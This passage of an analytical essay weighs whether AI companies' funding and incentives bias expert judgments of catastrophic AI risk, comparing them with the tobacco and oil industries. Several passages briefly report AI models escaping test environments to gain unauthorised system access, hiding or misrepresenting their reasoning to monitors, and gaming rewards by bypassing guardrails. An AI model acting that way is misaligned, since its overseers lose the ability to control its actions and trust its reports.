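| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 12% | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 2% | 5.03 years |

The "highly cited" column exaggerates the companies' lead. It is based on the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. The index is 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, and dividing each by the number of papers gives the column's 12% and 4%. A company-funded paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, compared with 893 for one with public or nonprofit funding. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for papers with other funding.

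Money may not be the cause of that lead. Companies can choose researchers who are already successful, and they pay for popular tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, that other researchers cite when they use them.

The paper's full title also refers to "greater insularity", but its results don't support this. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but papers in each of the other two groups favoured their own group by a wider margin. The preference for recent work is real but tiny, at about three months (4.79 versus 5.03 years). Gnewuch and Ruas didn't measure whether company-funded authors wrote about risk or what they concluded.

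Social media research provides more detailed evidence on whether company ties affect which topics researchers study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties from the last three to five years, the period covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

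The study found company ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a company tie. Only 21% of authors had any tie, and the most connected tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. A small group of well-connected researchers therefore co-wrote many of the field's most prominent papers.

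Papers with company ties were overrepresented in research on how people share misinformation and underrepresented in research on how platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred studies that put the responsibility on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't establish the cause. Funding may have changed what researchers studied, companies may have picked those who already studied users, or researchers may have attracted company offers because they were prominent. The analysis would also count having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee as a tie, though that is a weak reason to suspect a study of Facebook.

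Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers in top journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Like the social media figures, this one doesn't measure whether the ties changed what the authors wrote.

### What staff may publish and say

Scientists at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. These rules have ordinary purposes, such as protecting inventions, but they also let managers block a paper on a product's dangers without explaining why.

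Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons, and note that it has taken on more product work. Microsoft and three of the six universities studied also published noticeably less, so secrecy can't explain the whole decline. It is unclear whether papers on risk fell more than papers on other subjects.

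Contracts can restrict what employees say after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from the agreements.

Google DeepMind is now in a similar dispute. On November 4, 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that researchers in London wanted Google to change contract clauses that stop them from criticising the company even after they leave. Dozens of UK employees had discussed the contracts on an internal platform, according to a summary in Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*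 (2026). In contracts for new staff, the clause now applies only during employment. The researchers want older contracts changed in the same way.

Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, calls the clauses a legally binding censorship regime. That goes too far if Google really doesn't enforce them, but an unenforced clause can still deter former employees, who have to trust that the company won't change its mind. Such clauses probably suppress specific evidence more than general warnings. Someone can say that advanced AI could cause human extinction without criticising Google, but a claim that Google ignored a failed safety test does criticise the company, and it would be much more useful to a regulator.

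### What researchers believe

Surveys that separate company researchers from academics can show whether the two groups' opinions differ. The largest cited here, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

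One open-ended question asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4.0% gave answers that the researchers classed separately as "alignment and control", which partly concerns the same danger. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks. Few researchers put extinction first, but the others don't necessarily dismiss it. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that when the research group AI Impacts asked about probability instead, in a large survey, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above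 10%.

In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if employers influenced opinions. But they were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their main worry, both awkward subjects for an AI company. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of academics. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference by employer for existential risk.

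The groups gave similar answers on most other questions. For example, 43% of company researchers and 47% of academics thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on someone's text or images. A majority of all respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

Expectations about the technology made a clearer difference. Among respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. (The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

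Field asked more directly about catastrophe, in a much smaller survey of 111 AI experts. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. At first sight, working for a company is associated with greater scepticism about the risk.

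The gap between industry and academia is too small to support that conclusion. The percentages published for each profession fit a total of 86 people, of whom 14 worked in industry and 57 in academia. Answers to this statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 across all respondents. If the spread was similar within each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.35.

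The observed gap is 0.30, less than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.0, which is consistent with a sizeable difference in industry's direction or a smaller one in the opposite direction. A survey would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.30.

Industry respondents were also slightly less inclined than academics to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), though that gap could be due to chance too.

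The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much too large to be due to chance, even though, judging by the averages, only seven safety researchers seem to have answered the survey. But the gap is weak evidence about how the job affects people's views. Most of these researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one.

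## The comparison with tobacco and climate denial

Surveys have not settled whether working for an AI company makes people play down catastrophe, so some who fear advanced AI point to the history of other industries. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, did so in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (2022). He said tobacco companies grew rich enough to buy off the system meant to restrain them, and oil companies spent heavily on "manufacturing doubt" about the harm they did. He thinks AI companies have begun to do the same, starting with universities. A public-health conference would never accept Philip Morris as its main sponsor, but Google and Facebook have booths at NeurIPS, the biggest AI conference, and Tegmark complained that speakers on AI ethics there fail to mention their company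 grants.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already made a similar case in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), with more emphasis on livelihoods. He wrote that people whose careers and stock options depend on "unobstructed development of AI" find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) was blunter, accusing technology companies of "aping" Big Tobacco over something that might end all human life.

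Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies control the means of studying the harm.
2. They profit if lawmakers and the public dismiss the risk.
3. They do dismiss it, or pay others to.
4. Their dismissal contradicts what the evidence has established.

If all four claims hold, lawmakers should trust an AI company's reassurance about extinction only as much as a cigarette maker's reassurance about cancer. The comparison depends mostly on the claim about evidence, because *manufactured doubt* is an industry's deliberate effort to make an established harm look scientifically uncertain. If nobody has established the harm, a biased and self-serving company can still be right.

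### What the tobacco and oil companies did

In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss new findings that linked smoking to cancer. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. The public relations man John W. Hill had persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the committee paid for research that would amplify the sceptics and keep a controversy going. Half a century later Gladys Kessler, the judge in the US government's case against the companies, found that they had "known many of these facts for at least 50 years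 or more" and had denied them to the public throughout that time (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016).

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched the warming that followed to within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the method. On average the companies' scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did. Yet most of the public communications by Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil promoted doubt.

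Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment, so they have an interest of their own. That interest hardly matters here, because anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. Five of the 12 documents that contained projections were peer-reviewed papers, so some of this science was public. The company's scientists told their managers and fellow scientists something different from what the company said in its publicity.

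### Control and motive

Tobacco and oil companies never controlled the evidence. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers without data from Philip Morris, and climate scientists had their own models, which performed about as well as Exxon's. AI companies have much more control, because outsiders know about an unreleased model only what its developer discloses. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no plans to release the model externally.

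The premise that industry controls the research is truer of AI than of tobacco or fossil fuels. That same control makes the rest of the argument harder to prove. Outside scientists could show that the cigarette companies were wrong, but outsiders can't yet determine whether AI companies are right about their strongest models.

Whether companies profit from dismissing the risk depends on what they sell. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so it would lose sales if training slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose from a slowdown too. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two as trying to persuade investors that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are not unacceptably dangerous, and those audiences want different messages. Unlike a cigarette maker, which could hardly advertise that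 its product kills, an AI company may also benefit from a warning, because a model capable enough to be dangerous is probably capable enough to be worth paying for.

### Who in the industry dismisses the risk

The comparison is weaker here because the leading AI developers have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone, whereas no tobacco chief executive signed a similar warning about cigarettes in 1954. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

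Some AI companies have continued to discuss extreme risks publicly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), which compares what companies say about these risks, found that DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly in interviews, but the leaders of its parent, Google, do not. A later edition reports that OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than humans) as "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025.

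Staff have gone further than their employers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Fortune (2026) reports that another researcher, Marks, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, this is the opposite of what one would expect if salary and stock made employees complacent.

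Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, which is a lot for a news story but doesn't show what share of the staff held these views. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

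Many people also dismiss the risk, and some of them are richer than those who warn of it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS News in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science. A few days later, he called such fears a distraction, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) makes clear that his best-known line, that there is a "0% chance" of doom, was about the world ending by 2030, while Hubinger's 10% covers a decade. Huang also prefers existing laws to new AI regulation, as one would expect from someone in his position.

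While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued that language models cannot reason, plan or understand the physical world well enough to threaten anyone, and that people who fear a takeover are projecting a human urge to dominate onto machines that would not have one. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that software had not evolved a will to survive. He also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about this had.

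LeCun's view of what language models can do now looks wrong, since an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. His point about motives is still in dispute. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly don't assume that it would want power for its own sake. They worry that training rewards a model for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. A model that did this on a large enough scale could do great harm without any wish to dominate.

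A defender of the tobacco comparison can reply that signing a statement demands little. A company that warns of extinction is as free to keep building as one that denies the danger, and its lobbyists can still fight regulation. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused technology companies of calling for regulation in public and fiercely resisting it in private. He also drew the comparison with tobacco, and wanted the EU to restrict their lobbying just as public-health officials had eventually shut out cigarette companies. However, his main concern was discrimination and other present harms, and a company can resist a rule without denying a risk. A charge of hypocrisy may well be fair, but it describes companies that told the public about the danger and went ahead anyway, whereas Big Tobacco's offence was to keep smokers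 from believing that cigarettes were dangerous.

Nvidia's chief executive, some of Meta's leaders and some investors have dismissed the risk, as the comparison assumes, but the three developers whose heads signed the statement have not. Researchers have not shown that company funding leads others to dismiss it.

### What the evidence has established

By the time the US Surgeon General reported on smoking in 1964, researchers had counted deaths among smokers. Exxon's scientists made forecasts of global warming that matched later temperature measurements. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI has to rely on indirect evidence and argument.

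Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing AI systems. He considers "skepticism" the reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent AI, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. Elsewhere in the paper he describes sceptics as doubting the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". That consensus is weak evidence of risk, since people tend to join the community because they are already worried.

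The indirect evidence has grown stronger since he wrote. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. These are real failures of control, but predicting extinction from them also requires believing that much more capable models will fail in the same way, that safety methods won't catch up in time, and that people won't be able to contain the damage. Experts who accept all the reported incidents still disagree about those assumptions.

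Huang's dismissal thus differs from a cigarette company's in an important respect, because there is no settled finding for him to contradict. But this uncertainty justifies neither a figure of 0%, even for 2030, nor Hubinger's 10%.

The best reply is that the companies may have decisive evidence they haven't made public. Exxon's scientists were warning their managers about global warming in 1977, but journalists did not uncover the memos until 2015. Someone who concluded in 1990 that Exxon didn't know about global warming, because no public document showed that it did, would have been wrong. An AI company could be withholding equally damaging test results today.

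AI companies' unreleased files could show the same pattern as Exxon's, but that could be said whatever the files contain, so it isn't evidence of what is in them. It is a good reason to demand access. The leaks so far don't closely match the Exxon pattern. At Anthropic, alarming internal results have gone together with alarming public statements, some from the head of a safety team. A closer match would be a company whose leaders dismissed the risk while its own researchers were telling them it was serious. Nobody has published such records from Nvidia or Meta. Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote the Exxon study, discussed the tobacco and fossil fuel playbook with the Center for Humane Technology, which presented telling real uncertainty from manufactured doubt as an urgent problem for AI. The problem is also unusually hard because so little of the evidence is public.

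### The charge that companies exaggerate

Other critics accuse the industry of playing up catastrophic risks rather than denying them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, agrees that technology companies copy Big Tobacco when they defend social media in court. But he argues that they flood the AI debate with possible future catastrophes so that politicians will neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that researchers have already documented. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to rank a hypothetical danger alongside climate change and pandemics, which were already hurting millions of people.

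A second version concerns *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, said after the British government's AI safety summit in 2023 that letting industry set the tone would produce regulation that "further entrenches industry interests". LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this. Huang shares the suspicion, and said of AI leaders who issue warnings that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a remark that Hong (2026) took as its title. The simplest version is that talk of extinction is advertising. Many people read Hubinger's post this way, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

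Each version predicts something about how the companies behave, so it is possible to check.

If companies want rules that burden smaller rivals, their lobbyists should ask for licences and compulsory tests, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Altman did propose licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Amodei stands apart from the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, and most of the industry's lobbying in Brussels and Washington also looks like ordinary opposition to regulation. Anthropic fits the capture theory better because it spends money to support safeguards, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology would do that too. Its 2025 endorsement of California's SB 53 is some evidence of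 sincerity, because the strictest duties in that bill fall on large developers such as Anthropic and spare small ones.

If the aim is diversion, companies should welcome duties that concern future catastrophes and fight those that concern present harms. The best evidence for this is the EU's Code of Practice, which kept loss of control on its compulsory list but not discrimination. But the companies' known requests in Brussels, where a diversion would have helped them most, hardly mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril's timeline also has a weak point. He doubts the sincerity of the executives, including Elon Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium and then ignored it. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

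If AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, the talk should cost them nothing. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A delay before a share offering is expensive, which counts against the advertising theory. But the delay was short, and by early September the company was promising a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities reserved at first for trusted testers. Announcing that a product is too powerful for ordinary customers can also be good publicity. Altman's earlier statements don't fit the theory neatly either. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In a 2024 essay, when he had a large business to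 promote, the only harm he mentioned was disruption to jobs. That change looks more like the tobacco industry playing down the dangers of its product than like advertising, though OpenAI has issued warnings since then.

### How far to discount an interested witness

Both accusations are about motives. A bad motive doesn't make a claim false, but it does change how much the claim should persuade a listener. The following numbers are purely illustrative.

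Suppose someone starts at even odds that AI poses a serious risk. An independent expert would deny the risk 90% of the time if it were absent and 20% of the time if it were present. By Bayes' rule, the probability of serious risk after the expert denies it is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

Now suppose the expert works for a company that profits from reassurance, and would deny a real risk 60% of the time. The same calculation now gives a 40% chance that the risk is real. The denial is still evidence against the risk, but much weaker evidence. If the expert would deny the risk 90% of the time whether or not it was real, the estimate would stay at 50% and the listener could ignore the denial.

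The same reasoning applies to warnings. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical expert whose employer or campaign gains from alarm, and who would therefore often warn even if there were no risk.

| Speaker | Says | Chance of saying it if risk is absent | Chance if risk is present | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No serious risk | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Gains from reassurance | No serious risk | 90% | 60% | 40% |
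| Independent | Serious risk | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| Gains from alarm | Serious risk | 50% | 80% | 62% |

Critics already apply this discount to campaigners. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about the AI Impacts survey, in which half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Some of the survey's funding came from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has also paid for campaigns on the subject, and critics thought the questions took the danger for granted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, objected that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. These are all reasons to give the 5% less weight, but not to think the true figure is zero.

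The number of experts who agree can also mislead. If ten experts with a stake in the answer denied the risk, treating their denials as independent would lower the estimate from 50% to below 2%. But ten people with the same employer may share incentives and blind spots, so their combined testimony could be worth little more than one person's. The same caution applies to warnings signed by hundreds of people.

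A denial should raise our estimate of a danger only when the speaker is more likely to deny a real danger than an unreal one. The cigarette companies came close to meeting this condition, since they launched their campaign because research had linked smoking to disease. To read Huang's denials the same way, a critic would need some sign, beyond the fact that he sells the chips, that Nvidia speaks up because it has seen alarming evidence.
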